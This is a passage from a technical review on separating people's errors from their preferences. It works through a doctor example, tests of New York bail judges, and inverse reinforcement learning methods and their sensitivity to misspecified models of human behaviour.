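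Varying the base rate also exposes neglect, and is particularly useful for detecting misweighting. By the earlier formula, the inferred log-odds of c change by 1 − a/b for each unit change in the log-odds of the base rate. For the doctor with a = 0.5 and b = 1, they change half as much as the log-odds of the base rate, so the observer can infer that a/b is 1/2. But this method identifies only the ratio, so it cannot detect a doctor whose two weights are equally low, or the doctor who distorts probabilities.

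A known change in the stakes can reveal both. Suppose the treatment becomes twice as harmful to patients who don't need it but stays just as useful to those who do. The error-free doctor's cost ratio halves. If a doctor puts a weight of b on the evidence, her apparent log-odds of c shift by log(2)/b instead of log(2). For the doctor who distorts probabilities, the exponent of 0.69 takes the place of b, and her apparent cost ratio falls from 7.5 to 2.7. Her cutoff rises to 0.268, so in the 20% ward she stops treating patients with pain and a normal ECG, whose probability is 0.25. Any error-free doctor who matched the original record would still treat them.

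The observer has to know that the change is twice as bad to her, not just twice as large in some medical unit. If each additional harm matters less to her than the one before, as in prospect theory's value function, the observer will wrongly attribute part of this attitude to how she handles probabilities.

Asking each doctor once for her probability distinguishes the one who ignores ECGs from the other two, but it doesn't distinguish the one who distorts probabilities from the one who makes no errors, since both correctly say 13%. If a doctor both misweights the evidence and distorts probabilities, observing how her decisions change with the stakes reveals only the product of b and the distortion exponent. Her stated probabilities reveal b, and dividing the product by b gives the exponent. This assumes she acts on the same probabilities she states.

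The observer can draw conclusions from these data only by considering a short list of explanations. The planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the doctor wants would also fit every row of the table. So would a doctor who starts reading ECGs when the base rate rises, or one who minds missing a heart attack less when the patient has no pain.

### A test on New York judges

In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2022) studies decision makers such as doctors and judges, who predict an uncertain outcome and may have information that the researcher lacks. He proves that no pattern of decisions can reveal a mistaken prediction if every recorded characteristic of a case may also affect the decision maker's preferences. Any apparent mistake could instead reflect a special concern for cases of that kind.

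Rambachan separates errors from preferences with an exclusion restriction, which assumes that certain characteristics affect the decision maker's predictions but not her preferences. For example, a judge may be more lenient with young defendants because of their age, but use a defendant's record of missed court dates only to predict whether he will miss the next one.

The test is then whether any cases were decided in the wrong order of risk. Consider a judge who decides whether to release defendants before trial and wants to avoid releasing people who will not return to court. Among defendants who are alike in the characteristics that may affect her preferences, she should release those whose risk is below some limit and detain the rest. She may use private information to judge their risk, but if her predictions are accurate, no group she releases can have a higher average risk than a group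 she detains. Suppose that 40% of the defendants she releases from the riskiest tenth fail to appear, and that at most 25% of those she detains from the safest tenth would have done so. If her predictions were accurate, no risk limit or private information could explain these decisions.

Nobody observes whether a detained defendant would have appeared. Judges in New York City receive cases more or less at random within a given court and period, so the results of lenient judges give partial information about the defendants whom stricter judges detain. In another invented example, lenient judges release 90% of some group, and 10% of the whole group are released and fail to appear. Even if the 10% they detain would all have failed to appear, the failure rate for the whole group is at most 20%. If a stricter judge releases 70% of a comparable group, and 5% of the whole group are released and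 fail to appear, then at most another 15% would have failed to appear if released. These are all among the 30% she detains, so the failure rate for the detained defendants is at most 50%.

In *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) applied the test to the 25 judges who heard the most cases between November 2008 and November 2013, a total of 243,118 cases. They trained a statistical model on defendants whom other judges had released, used it to divide each judge's defendants into ten levels of predicted risk, and looked for levels in the wrong order. They repeated the test under four assumptions about which characteristics affect a judge's preferences: none; race; race and age; and race and whether the charge was a felony.

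At least 20% of the judges (five of the 25) made systematic prediction mistakes. The true share may be higher, because the test counts a judge as mistaken only if no private information could explain her decisions. The errors were consistently underreactions to the differences between defendants. Judges treated those with low and high predicted risk too much alike, and the violations came mainly from the two ends of the risk range.

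A judge could distinguish too little between defendants because she gives her evidence a weight below 1, like the doctor, or because she ignores part of the file. Rambachan's method measures how far beliefs respond to risk, so it shows that there is an error but cannot identify which of the models in the earlier sections describes it.

The conclusion also depends on the exclusion restriction. Rambachan and Ludwig describe their result as a test of a joint hypothesis, and give the example of family circumstances, which a judge may learn about in court but which the data do not record. If these circumstances make a defendant more likely to miss court and also make the judge more reluctant to detain him, her preference will look like a mistaken prediction. The data also predate New York's 2019 bail reform, so they are weak evidence of how judges decide now.

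Even with an exclusion restriction, a false belief about one race as a whole can look like a preference if researchers allow race to affect a judge's preferences, because the test then compares only defendants of the same race. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) attribute more than two thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants in New York to discrimination. They measure discrimination regardless of its source, and their term "racial bias" covers both preferences and inaccurate stereotypes. This is enough to show unequal treatment, but a court that wanted to correct it might need to know whether better information would change the judges' decisions.

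Knowing where the errors are is already useful. Rambachan estimates how welfare, measured by combining missed court dates with the detention rate, would change if an algorithm replaced the judges who failed the test. Replacing only their decisions about defendants at the extremes of predicted risk never reduced worst-case welfare and improved it by up to 20%. Replacing all their decisions could reduce worst-case welfare by up to 25%, depending on the weight given to detention relative to missed court dates.

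### Whether error-free preferences exist

All these methods assume that people have definite preferences behind their errors. The economists Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden dispute this in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016). They argue that behavioural economists imagine a rational agent with consistent preferences inside each person, trapped in a psychological shell that distorts its choices, and try to recover those preferences by removing the shell. They see little reason in psychology to believe that this agent exists. If a person's wishes depend on how she encounters a choice, correcting her reasoning need not produce a single set of preferences.

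The objection is weak for the doctor who ignores ECGs. She believes that a patient has a 25% chance of a heart attack when the file supports 13%, and we can show her the tracing and see how she responds. The objection is much stronger for the doctor who distorts probabilities, because she has every fact right. Calling her choice an error presupposes that she ought to minimise expected loss, which is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

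People do not agree on such assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 experiment by Slovic and Tversky on the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people violate expected utility theory. Participants disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after reading an argument for the other side. So if an observer asked the doctor to judge her own rationality, her answer might depend on how the question was put.

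Bernheim and Rangel, in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), propose a way to evaluate choices without first finding a hidden set of preferences. They compare what a person chooses under different conditions, such as different descriptions of the same options. If she sometimes chooses one option when another is available, and never the reverse, the first counts as better for her. If her choices conflict, the method does not rank the options unless there is independent evidence that she misunderstood them under some of the conditions. The observer may then discard the choices she made under those conditions.

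Suppose the doctor who distorts probabilities rejects her own policy once she sees the counts for 1,000 patients. Whether she is shown single patients or counts, she treats patients with both findings and leaves those without pain untreated, so Bernheim and Rangel's method supports these decisions. Her decisions about the other 279 patients depend on the description, and the method doesn't settle them unless somebody shows that one description misled her. An observer who insists on a single value of c has to decide which description to trust. If the candidate values are 0.1 and 0.2, software could avoid that choice by leaving those 279 patients to the doctor.

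## Inferring errors and preferences together from sequences of actions

So far the doctor has made one decision about each patient, but many activities, such as driving or finding somewhere to eat, take a series of actions. The steps a person takes can reveal errors that the outcome alone would not. For example, if a woman walks past one branch of a doughnut shop and then goes into the next, she probably did not set out to buy a doughnut.

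Methods for inferring errors and preferences from sequences of actions are forms of inverse reinforcement learning. They start with a model of planning that turns a reward function into actions, add parameters for the person's errors, and find the reward function and error parameters that make the observed actions most probable. Since any reward function can fit those actions if the planner is odd enough, each method also has to limit the possible errors or use information beyond the observed actions.

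### Temptation and false beliefs

Evans and colleagues model a person who walks around a small grid of streets looking for a place to eat. She may be wrong about which restaurants are open. She may also discount the future hyperbolically, so that a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures her impatience. People who discount this way change their minds as a reward gets closer. They may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but take the $100 once the 30 days are up.

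A naive planner does not foresee such changes of mind. Suppose Alice is naive, with k = 1, and doesn't mind walking. A doughnut is worth 10 to her and a meal at the vegetarian café 24. (These numbers are invented.) One doughnut shop is 2 steps away. The café is 5 steps away, and the route passes a second doughnut shop after 3 steps. At the start, the café is worth 24/6 = 4 to her and the nearer doughnut 10/3 = 3.3, so she sets out for the café. At the door of the second shop, the doughnut is worth the full 10 and the café only 24/3 = 8, so she goes in. A sophisticated planner with the same tastes would foresee this and might take a longer route to avoid the shop.

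An observer who knew that Alice was naive and had k = 1 could conclude that she values the café between two and three times as much as a doughnut. If she valued it less, she would have gone to the nearer shop, and if she valued it more, she would have resisted the second one.

Evans and colleagues assume that the observer does not know Alice's k or her type. They consider every combination of rewards, beliefs, type of planner, impatience and noise on a grid of values, treat all values as equally likely at first, and apply Bayes' rule to the observed route. For a route like Alice's, two explanations remain. Either her choices are very noisy, or she is naive and slightly prefers the café. A long detour to the café past a closed noodle shop could also mean that she wanted noodles and did not know the shop was closed.

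The researchers compared these inferences with people's judgements. In the first experiment, 120 participants learned that the walker knew the restaurants well and had chosen the café before. They rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the most plausible explanation of her route. In the second, participants were not given this background and wrote their own explanations. The three most common kinds of explanation were also the model's three highest-rated, and false beliefs and simple preferences came ahead of temptation in both rankings.

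In the third experiment, 50 participants saw someone choose doughnuts twice and the café once. The model gave a 59% probability that she preferred the café, and 54% of participants thought she did. A model without temptation infers a preference for doughnuts and has to treat the visit to the café as noise. Evans and colleagues report a 95% interval of 7 percentage points either way for the participants' figure, but with 50 participants that is one standard error. The correct interval is about twice as wide, so the result is consistent with an even split.

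Even close agreement would only show that the model's inferences match people's, not that either are right about the walker. The method works because the list of possible errors is short, and it can go wrong if the true explanation is not on that list. For example, someone who took a detour to avoid an acquaintance could look like someone avoiding doughnuts.

### Estimating the error where the goal is known

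If the observer knows what a person is trying to do, the gap between her actions and the best ones must come from error. Reddy, Dragan and Levine use this in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) to estimate false beliefs about how the world responds to actions. They first estimate a person's beliefs by watching her perform tasks with known rewards, then hold these beliefs fixed and infer her rewards in new tasks.

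Reddy and colleagues model the person as a noisy-rational planner. She computes the value Q of an action as the reward it brings plus the discounted value of continuing from where she believes it leads. They look for the beliefs that make her actions most probable, and penalise action values inconsistent with those beliefs.

A single task is not enough, because a person who believed that every button took her straight to the target might press any of them. The researchers therefore use several tasks with different targets and require one set of beliefs to explain her actions in all of them. They can also assume that she is confused only about which button does what.

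Reddy and colleagues first simulated users who were wrong about which way the buttons moved them on a grid of 49 squares. Each square was the target of one task. With 1,000 demonstrations per task, the method estimated these mistaken beliefs well when they were the same everywhere on the grid, and less well when they varied from place to place. A standard method could not recover the users' rewards when it assumed their beliefs were correct, but it could when it used the estimated beliefs. Reddy and colleagues also tried estimating beliefs and rewards together, without using tasks whose rewards were known. This worked better than guessing but much worse than the two-stage method.

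They then studied 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players' actions made more sense for a slower game than the real one, as if they underestimated gravity. The researchers built an assistant that used the slower game to infer where each player expected an action to take the craft, then chose the action that would bring the real craft closest to that point. With its help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less. Their agreement that the craft carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

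Nobody can observe the players' beliefs directly, so the improvement is the main evidence that the estimate of those beliefs was right. But the assistant also reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which might have helped regardless of what the players believed. The study compared the assistant only with no assistance. The study also did not test whether the method can infer what real people want, since the goal of the game was known.

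People can also plan badly because they leave things out, as the doctor does when she ignores ECGs. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model a driver who pictures only some of the objects on the road and then plans perfectly for that simplified picture. She tends to choose pictures that lead to good driving and contain few objects, but she also has habits of noticing or ignoring certain things. For a single object, their formula implies

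log-odds of noticing it = gain in expected reward from noticing it − 1 + λ

where the 1 is the mental effort of keeping one more object in mind and λ is her habit. A driver from a warm region might have a negative λ for ice. The observer knows the rewards and sees the route, but not which objects she noticed. Banerjee and colleagues therefore add up the probability of the route over all the pictures she might have had, and find the values of λ that make it largest.

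They tested this on 1,000 simulated drivers, each of whom drove 125 routes on a grid with ice, traffic cones and parked cars. The values of λ ranged from −50 to 50. The estimates were good for ice and cones but worse for parked cars. A driver loses 10 points for hitting a cone, so a strong habit can easily outweigh the benefit of noticing it. Hitting a parked car loses her 100 points and ends the trip, so she will usually notice a car in her way whatever her habit. The observer therefore learns little about that habit, which could be very dangerous if it ever prevailed.

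In the first ward, an observer could not distinguish the doctor who ignored ECGs from an error-free doctor with a different c. Observing routes can make this confusion less likely. One simulated driver tended to ignore ice and drove over two icy patches about equally often. Banerjee and colleagues tried to explain her routes with a model of a driver who pays full attention but may like driving on ice, make random errors or discount the future. The best-fitting version was noisier than the simulated driver and mostly avoided the second patch. Allowing for a taste for ice therefore did not adequately reproduce the effect of failing to notice it, though a more flexible reward function might have come closer.

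The method also recovered the habits of attention of 215 simulated drivers in ten traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Dataset, a collection of recorded road traffic. About 12 minutes of driving per driver was enough. However, the researchers simulated the drivers with the same model they then fitted to the behaviour, and the drivers never changed what they paid attention to during a trip. The method has not yet been tested on human drivers or extended to infer rewards and habits of attention together.

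### Letting a neural network learn the errors

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to avoid specifying the errors at all. They used a neural network as the planner, which takes a map and a reward function and outputs the probability of each action. They trained the network on a person's behaviour until it made the same mistakes. To infer an unknown reward, they held the network fixed and adjusted the reward until the output matched the person's actions.

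Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. This still allows the reversed explanation described earlier, in which she plans against her own rewards, so they tried two further assumptions. In one version, the observer knows the rewards in 7,000 tasks, trains the network on these and infers the rewards in another 1,000. In the other, the observer knows no rewards but assumes that the person is close to optimal. The observer first trains the network to imitate a perfect planner in simulated tasks, then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour in 8,000 tasks.

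The test used 12 simulated walkers on grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried a reward or a penalty. One walker planned perfectly. Five had systematic errors, such as naive temptation, short-sightedness or overconfidence about where a step would lead. The other six were noisy versions of these. The score is the reward that a perfect planner would earn by relying on the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum:

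| Walker | Network, assumes perfect planning | Network, assumes noisy-rational planning | Network learns errors, some rewards known | Network learns errors, no rewards known | Exact planner, assumes near-perfect planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 98.1 |
| Naive | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 | 96.1 |
| Noisy-rational | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 | 8.7 |
| Naive and noisy | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 47.7 |
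| Average of all 12 | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |

On average, learning the errors worked better than assuming either standard model with the same kind of network. When no rewards were known, it was essential to assume that people are close to optimal. Without initial training on a perfect planner, the average score fell from 86.4% to 2.6%.

Shah and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the network's imprecision lowers the score more than learning the errors raises it. The last column of the table shows the scores when an exact calculation replaces the network. When the walker is perfect, this exact planner scores about ten points more than the learned planners. But the full results support the conclusion only for walkers without noise. The exact planner's average over all 12 walkers is well below that of both learned planners, because it does very badly with several of the noisy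 ones. An exact planner with a suitable model of noise might have beaten them all, but Shah and colleagues did not test one.

The exact planner also scored 96.1% for the naive walker, although it incorrectly modelled her as planning almost perfectly. In these grids, systematic errors without noise did little harm to the inference. Shah and colleagues suggest that this is because a walker who eventually reaches the best square reveals where it is, and a helper needs to know little else. The experiment is therefore a poor test of whether learning systematic errors is worthwhile in harder problems, where the helper also needs to know how the person weighs outcomes against each other.

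They expected better planning networks to make the approach practical. Six years later, Banerjee and colleagues had a capable, pretrained driving network and simulated inattention by hiding vehicles from it. But they again specified the errors by hand, with only three parameters for habits of attention in the traffic scenes.

### Mistakes that recur, differ between people or fade

The noisy-rational model treats each action as a separate random draw, so making a mistake once does not make it more likely again. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) instead models a person as drawing a whole policy once, where a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The probability density of a policy is proportional to exp(β × its expected total reward). Better policies therefore have higher density, but a person who draws a bad one keeps using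 it. An observer can use Bayes' rule to shift the distribution towards policies that fit the person's past actions.

The following original calculation applies this to patients with pain and a normal ECG, whom a doctor with c = 0.2 should not treat. In the noisy-rational model with β = 10, she treats each of them with probability 33%, whatever she did before. In the policy model, her treatment rate for this group is random, and its average can be set to the same 33%. The probability that she treats the next such patient then rises to 53% after the observer sees her treat one, and to 90% after ten in a row.

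This changes what the observer concludes about the doctor's preferences. Under the noisy-rational model, treating ten of these patients in a row favours c = 0.1 over c = 0.2 by about 250 to 1, because a doctor with c = 0.2 would have to make ten separate mistakes. Under the policy model, the ten treatments favour c = 0.1 by only about 4 to 1, because a single bad habit would explain them all, so the observer still considers it possible that the doctor is making a mistake.

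Laidlaw and Dragan used neural networks to approximate the distribution because it is too complex to write out for realistic tasks. They tested the approximation in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game with known goals, where it predicted human play about as well as models trained on far more human data. The distribution ranks bad habits only by how much reward they lose, not by how common they are among people, so it treats a bizarre mistake as being as likely as a common one that loses the same reward.

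If several people pursue the same goal, an observer can also compare them. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, use records that show who performed each demonstration. Each person i acts on a distorted version of a shared reward function:

reward that person i pursues = shared reward + deviation εᵢ

Each demonstrator's deviation from the shared reward measures her accuracy, and her rationality parameter βᵢ measures her precision. IRLEED alternates between working out how each person would act under the current estimates and adjusting the estimates to fit her demonstrations. More precise people have more influence on the shared reward. Standard inverse reinforcement learning treats all demonstrations as coming from one expert, and Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that the resulting policy performs only as well as the average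 demonstrator.

The data alone cannot separate the shared reward from the deviations. Suppose three noisy doctors are equally likely to treat or not at probabilities of 0.12, 0.20 and 0.28 respectively. A shared c of 0.20 with deviations of −0.08, 0 and 0.08 fits their choices exactly as well as a shared c of 0.12 with deviations of 0, 0.08 and 0.16. Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge that they cannot guarantee recovery of the true reward, and they extend the method with a term that penalises some reward functions. For example, a penalty on large deviations would favour a c of 0.20 here.

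They report better performance than standard methods with both simulated and human demonstrations. This shows that the method can produce good behaviour from flawed examples, but that is easier than finding out what the demonstrators value. An error that everyone makes would still look like a shared preference. If all three doctors had c = 0.2 but distorted probabilities as described earlier, they would all start treating at a probability of 0.118, and the method would find no deviation to correct.

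The methods above treat a person's errors as fixed, but people also learn. Abdel Sadek and colleagues obtain their guarantee for the whole reward function by assuming that a learner follows the noisy-rational model with her current estimate of each option's value, and that these estimates approach the truth. When each choice stands alone, the observer only needs to count how often she has picked each option:

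inferred reward = (log of the option's share − average log share) / β + a constant

For example, a person with β = 1 might try thrillers, comedies and documentaries equally often for 30 evenings, then settle into choosing them on 60%, 30% and 10% of evenings respectively. The true difference in reward between thrillers and documentaries is log 6 = 1.79. After the first 30 evenings, the observer infers no difference. The observer keeps counting those early choices, but their influence shrinks as later choices accumulate, so the estimate rises to about 1.54 after 300 evenings and 1.76 after 3,000.

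Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the observer's average error shrinks towards zero if the person being observed learns fast enough and keeps choosing every option some of the time. The bound on the error is inversely proportional to the share of choices that go to the least chosen option, so the observer may need a very long record to learn how much the person dislikes something they rarely pick. The observer also has to know β, which must stay the same while the person learns. The model would not fit someone who becomes more consistent with practice, or a Lunar Lander player who never stops misjudging the speed of the game.

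## What happens when the model of the human is wrong

No observer will ever have an exact model of how a person errs. An approximate model may be good enough, but the observer cannot judge this from its fit, because a wrong model can perfectly fit a long record of the person's decisions.

### A perfect fit to the wrong preferences

Suppose the doctor in the first ward neglects base rates (a = 0.5, b = 1), has c = 0.2 and never slips, so she treats everyone with at least one finding. An observer who does not know about her error fits the noisy-rational model, in which people choose better options more often, by finding the c and β that make her decisions most probable. She treats patients at 0.087 and above and leaves those at 0.007 untreated, so any c between these values separates the two groups perfectly. With such a c, a higher β always improves the fit. The figures below are an original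 calculation for 1,000 patients.

| Assumed β | Best-fitting c | Missed heart attack compared with a needless treatment | Average probability that the model gives to her actual decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 1.6 times as bad | 54% |
| 3 | 0.19 | 4.2 times as bad | 58% |
| 10 | 0.10 | 8.8 times as bad | 68% |
| 100 | 0.057 | 16 times as bad | 99% |
| Unlimited | 0.047 | 20 times as bad | 100% |

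The true ratio is 4. The estimate is almost right at β = 3, but only because two errors cancel. The observer has no reason to stop at 3, since the fit keeps improving as the estimate gets worse.

Data from other wards may not expose the problem. If the doctor also worked in wards with base rates of 20% and 50%, the model could still fit every decision in all three wards, with a c between 0.060 and 0.087. This range is narrower than before but still excludes the true value. A contradiction would appear only in a ward where most patients were having heart attacks. At a base rate of 80%, she would leave patients with neither finding untreated even though their probability of a heart attack was 0.20, while elsewhere she treats patients whose probability is 0.087.

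### When a small modelling error stays small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask whether a nearly correct model of the person guarantees that the inferred preferences are nearly correct. They measure a model's error by its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the person's real behaviour. To calculate this, they take the logarithm of each action's real probability divided by the probability the model gives it, and average over the actions the person takes. Both probabilities assume the person's true reward.

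In the worst case, a small error in the model of the human can cause a large error in the inferred reward. For any set of recorded actions on a continuous scale, Hong and colleagues construct a person who differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount, but whose inferred reward is wrong by a large part of the possible range. In their example, someone picks a number between 0 and 1, and an observer tries to infer whether she prefers low or high numbers. She prefers low numbers, but wildly overvalues a sliver of numbers next to 1 that is too thin to affect her average behaviour much. If the record contains a pick from the sliver, the observer concludes that she likes high numbers.

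Hong and colleagues consider such a case unlikely, since the person's bias has to coincide with exactly the actions in the record. They prove a more reassuring result for models that are strongly log-concave in the reward. This means that as the assumed reward moves away from the best-fitting one, the log-likelihood falls at least as fast as k/2 times the squared distance, for some constant k above zero. Then

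average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/k) × model error

With unlimited data, the observer picks the reward that fits best, so it fits at least as well as the true reward. The improvement in fit cannot exceed the model error at the true reward, because divergence cannot be negative. Log-concavity then ensures that if the improvement in fit is small, the inferred reward is close to the true one. The bound is on the squared error, so halving the guaranteed error in the reward requires a model with a quarter of the divergence.

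The doctor example shows why this does not help the observer in practice. When β = 10, the noisy-rational model has an error of 0.485 at the true c of 0.2. Using the curvature between the true and inferred values, the bound allows the inferred c to be off by up to 0.27, and it is actually off by 0.10. When β = 100, the model error is 2.76, because the model assigns almost no probability to a doctor with c = 0.2 treating patients at 13%. The theorem therefore guarantees little. But the observer cannot calculate the model error without knowing the true c, and sees only that the model fits very well at the wrong value.

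The likelihood can also fail to be log-concave in ordinary situations. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid in which moving up is the best first step when the unknown reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Someone who moves up could therefore have a low reward or a high one, so the likelihood has two peaks.

For two kinds of error, they bound the divergence itself. It is at most proportional to the person's mistake about where actions lead, or to the difference between her discount factor and the assumed one. (A discount factor of 0.98 means that a reward one step later counts for 98% as much.) But the constants are enormous. With five actions, a largest reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.98, as in their grids, the bound is 75,000 times the mistake about where actions lead. No realistic mistake is small enough to make that bound useful, so the case for optimism rests mainly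 on the experiments.

In the grid experiments, simulated people walked towards a distant goal or settled for a nearer, less valuable waypoint. A move went astray 30% of the time. Some walkers underestimated this risk and others cared too little about the future. The error in the inferred value of the goal grew less than proportionally with the error in the model of the walker.

Hong and colleagues also collected demonstrations from 10 people playing Lunar Lander, with the landing pad in varying positions, and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. An observer that assumed near-optimal play had to infer where the pad was, and its estimate improved as the researchers mixed more of the imitator into its model.

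This is encouraging, but the observer had only one number to infer, and the mixing moved the model directly towards the truth. Researchers who improve a model usually correct one bias at a time, which can make the inference worse. One example is the doctor who counts a program's reading of the ECG as separate evidence but gives it half weight. Her two errors cancel, so she treats only patients with both findings. An observer who assumes no errors infers a c between 0.129 and 0.667, which includes the true value of 0.2. An observer who knows about the double counting but not the half weight infers a c between 0.36 and 0.92.

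### Which mistakes the standard models tolerate

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) ask which departures from a model of human behaviour are harmless when the observer has unlimited data. They examine three standard models: perfect optimisation, the noisy-rational model, and maximum causal entropy, in which a person maximises reward plus a bonus for unpredictable actions. They call a departure harmless if the inferred reward has the same best policies as the true one or, by a stricter standard, if the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

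Of the three models, the noisy-rational model is the least affected by wrong assumptions about the human. Assuming the wrong β only rescales the reward, so the inferred ranking stays the same. If the observer needs only the best policy, the model works for anyone whose most frequent action in each situation is the best one, whatever the pattern of her mistakes. It therefore works with many kinds of noise, but it fails for the doctor because she always treats patients who have pain and a normal ECG, so her most frequent action in that situation is the wrong one.

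None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of how actions change the environment. Suppose the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.9, but the person's is 0.89. For the observer, a reward of 900 for entering a café and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it one step later cancel exactly, so adding both to any inferred reward doesn't change its fit. For the person, the penalty is worth only 890 when she enters, so the visit gains her 10. Multiplying both amounts by a thousand raises her gain to 10,000, while they still cancel for the observer. However small the difference in discount factors, some rewards that look equivalent to the observer will be very different for the person.

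In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate replace the yes-or-no question with a distance between rewards, based on how differently they rank policies. They conclude that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors.

This result seems to contradict Hong and colleagues' because the two papers make different assumptions. Hong and colleagues assume that rewards are bounded and that the data would identify the true reward if the model of the human were right. In their experiments, the observer knew everything about the reward except one number, so it could not infer a hidden bonus for entering cafés. Skalse and Abate allow any reward function. An observer with a short list of plausible rewards is therefore much safer than one that learns a reward from scratch with a neural network.

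### Treating a biased person as merely noisy

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) compare a range of biases in *Human irrationality*, by writing each as a change to the Bellman equation. This equation defines the value of a situation as the reward for the best action plus the discounted value of where it leads:

V(s) = max over actions a of [r(s, a) + γ × average of V(s′)]

Here s′ is the next situation, and the average weights each s′ by the probability of reaching it. People can depart from each part of the equation. Replacing the maximum with a random choice that favours better actions gives a noisy-rational person, lowering γ gives a short-sighted one, and shifting the probabilities towards good outcomes gives an optimist.

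Chan and colleagues found that an observer who treats a systematically biased person as noisy-rational does much worse than one who models the bias correctly. Sometimes the observer would do better to ignore the behaviour and rely on the prior.

The doctor who neglects base rates is such a case. With no data on her and a uniform prior on c from 0 to 1, decision software would use the average, 0.5. It would treat only patients with both findings, which is right by her own values and has a loss of 42.2 per 1,000 patients. Software that used the fitted c of 0.047 would treat everyone with at least one finding, for a loss of 69.8. The fitted estimate is therefore worse than having no data, although the prior does well here only because 0.5 happens to fall between 0.129 and 0.667, the range of c that gives the right treatments in this ward.

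The same study found that a biased person can reveal more about her preferences than a perfectly rational one, provided the observer has the right model of the bias. For example, a conservative doctor (a = 1, b = 0.5) with c = 0.2 treats only patients with both findings, as an error-free doctor would. The error-free doctor's decisions show only that c is between 0.129 and 0.667. The conservative doctor puts the risk at 0.32 for patients with both findings and at 0.11 for those with pain and a normal ECG. An observer who knows this can infer that c is between 0.11 and 0.32, so a missed heart attack is between 2.1 and 7.8 times as bad as a needless treatment. This range is narrower because her bias brings her risk estimates for the two groups closer together, while c still lies between them.

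The advantage depends on knowing the bias. An observer who mistook an error-free doctor for a conservative one would get the same narrow range, but it might not contain her c.

### Choosing β for a biased person

Researchers often set β to 1 or some other convenient value. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, study the effect of estimating it instead. In a calibration phase, they tell the person which reward to pursue and find the β that best explains her choices, then keep that β fixed while inferring an unknown reward. In simulations on grids with coloured squares, they used four calibration rewards with five pieces of feedback on each, then five pieces of feedback on the unknown reward. They scored each method by its regret, the reward a planner loses by relying on the inferred reward.

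When the simulated people were truly noisy-rational, estimating β did about as well as knowing it. Overestimating β did much more harm than underestimating it. Ghosal and colleagues explain this by showing that a choice with a loss of L has probability at most exp(−β × L) under the true reward. A high assumed β therefore turns a small mistake into strong evidence against the truth. If the doctor treats one patient with pain and a normal ECG, that choice favours c = 0.1 over c = 0.2 by 1.7 to 1 when β = 10, but by more than 1,100 to 1 when β = 100.

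They also argue that underestimating β does little harm when the decision maker is perfect, because the true reward has the highest likelihood at any β. The proof leaves out the denominator of the choice formula, which changes with the reward, and the claim fails in the first ward. For an error-free doctor with c = 0.2, an observer who assumes β = 10 gets a best-fitting c of 0.50, and software with that c would still treat the right patients. But at β = 1 the best-fitting c is 1, as if the doctor did not mind missed heart attacks, and the software would treat nobody. A low β is a reasonable precaution with few observations and a sensible prior, but with a long record, a β that is far too low can mislead as much as one that is far too high.

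Ghosal and colleagues then simulated people with systematic biases. An estimated β gave lower regret than the default of 1 for short-sighted people and for people who judged an experience by its most intense moment, but not for optimists. The estimated β stayed about the same across rewards for the short-sighted people. It varied more for the optimists, so a value from the calibration tasks suited the real task less well. A stable β and a close fit were not always enough to infer the reward, because with extreme short-sightedness the noisy-rational model could reproduce the behaviour equally well under almost every reward.

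Unlike in these results, fitting β made the estimate worse in the doctor example, because the observer fitted β and c together. A fitted β can absorb a bias only if the bias looks like error, and for that the observer has to know the goal. Suppose the hospital asks the doctor to decide practice cases as if c were 0.2. She treats patients whom she should leave untreated, and the best-fitting β is 8.5. With β fixed at 8.5, her real record gives a c of 0.11 and a cost ratio of 8, which is twice the true ratio but much closer to it than 20.

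However, the value depends on the practice task. If the hospital sets c to 0.1, she makes fewer and less serious mistakes, the fitted β is 84, and the inferred cost ratio is 16. At c = 0.5 she makes no mistakes, so β again has no limit. In this respect, base-rate neglect resembles the optimism in the simulations. Calibrating at several stakes would at least show that no single β describes her.

Ghosal and colleagues also tested their method on seven people, who gave demonstrations with deliberately slippery controls and chose between pairs of routes. Estimating β improved inference from the demonstrations and did not worsen inference from the choices, which people found easy. The gain was especially large when the program could decide which kind of feedback to request. In simulations, demonstrations were the most informative kind when people were very consistent, but comparisons of two routes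 were more informative when people were erratic. A wrong β can therefore lead the program to request less informative feedback as well as to misinterpret the feedback it receives. With only seven participants, the study provides preliminary evidence about real people.

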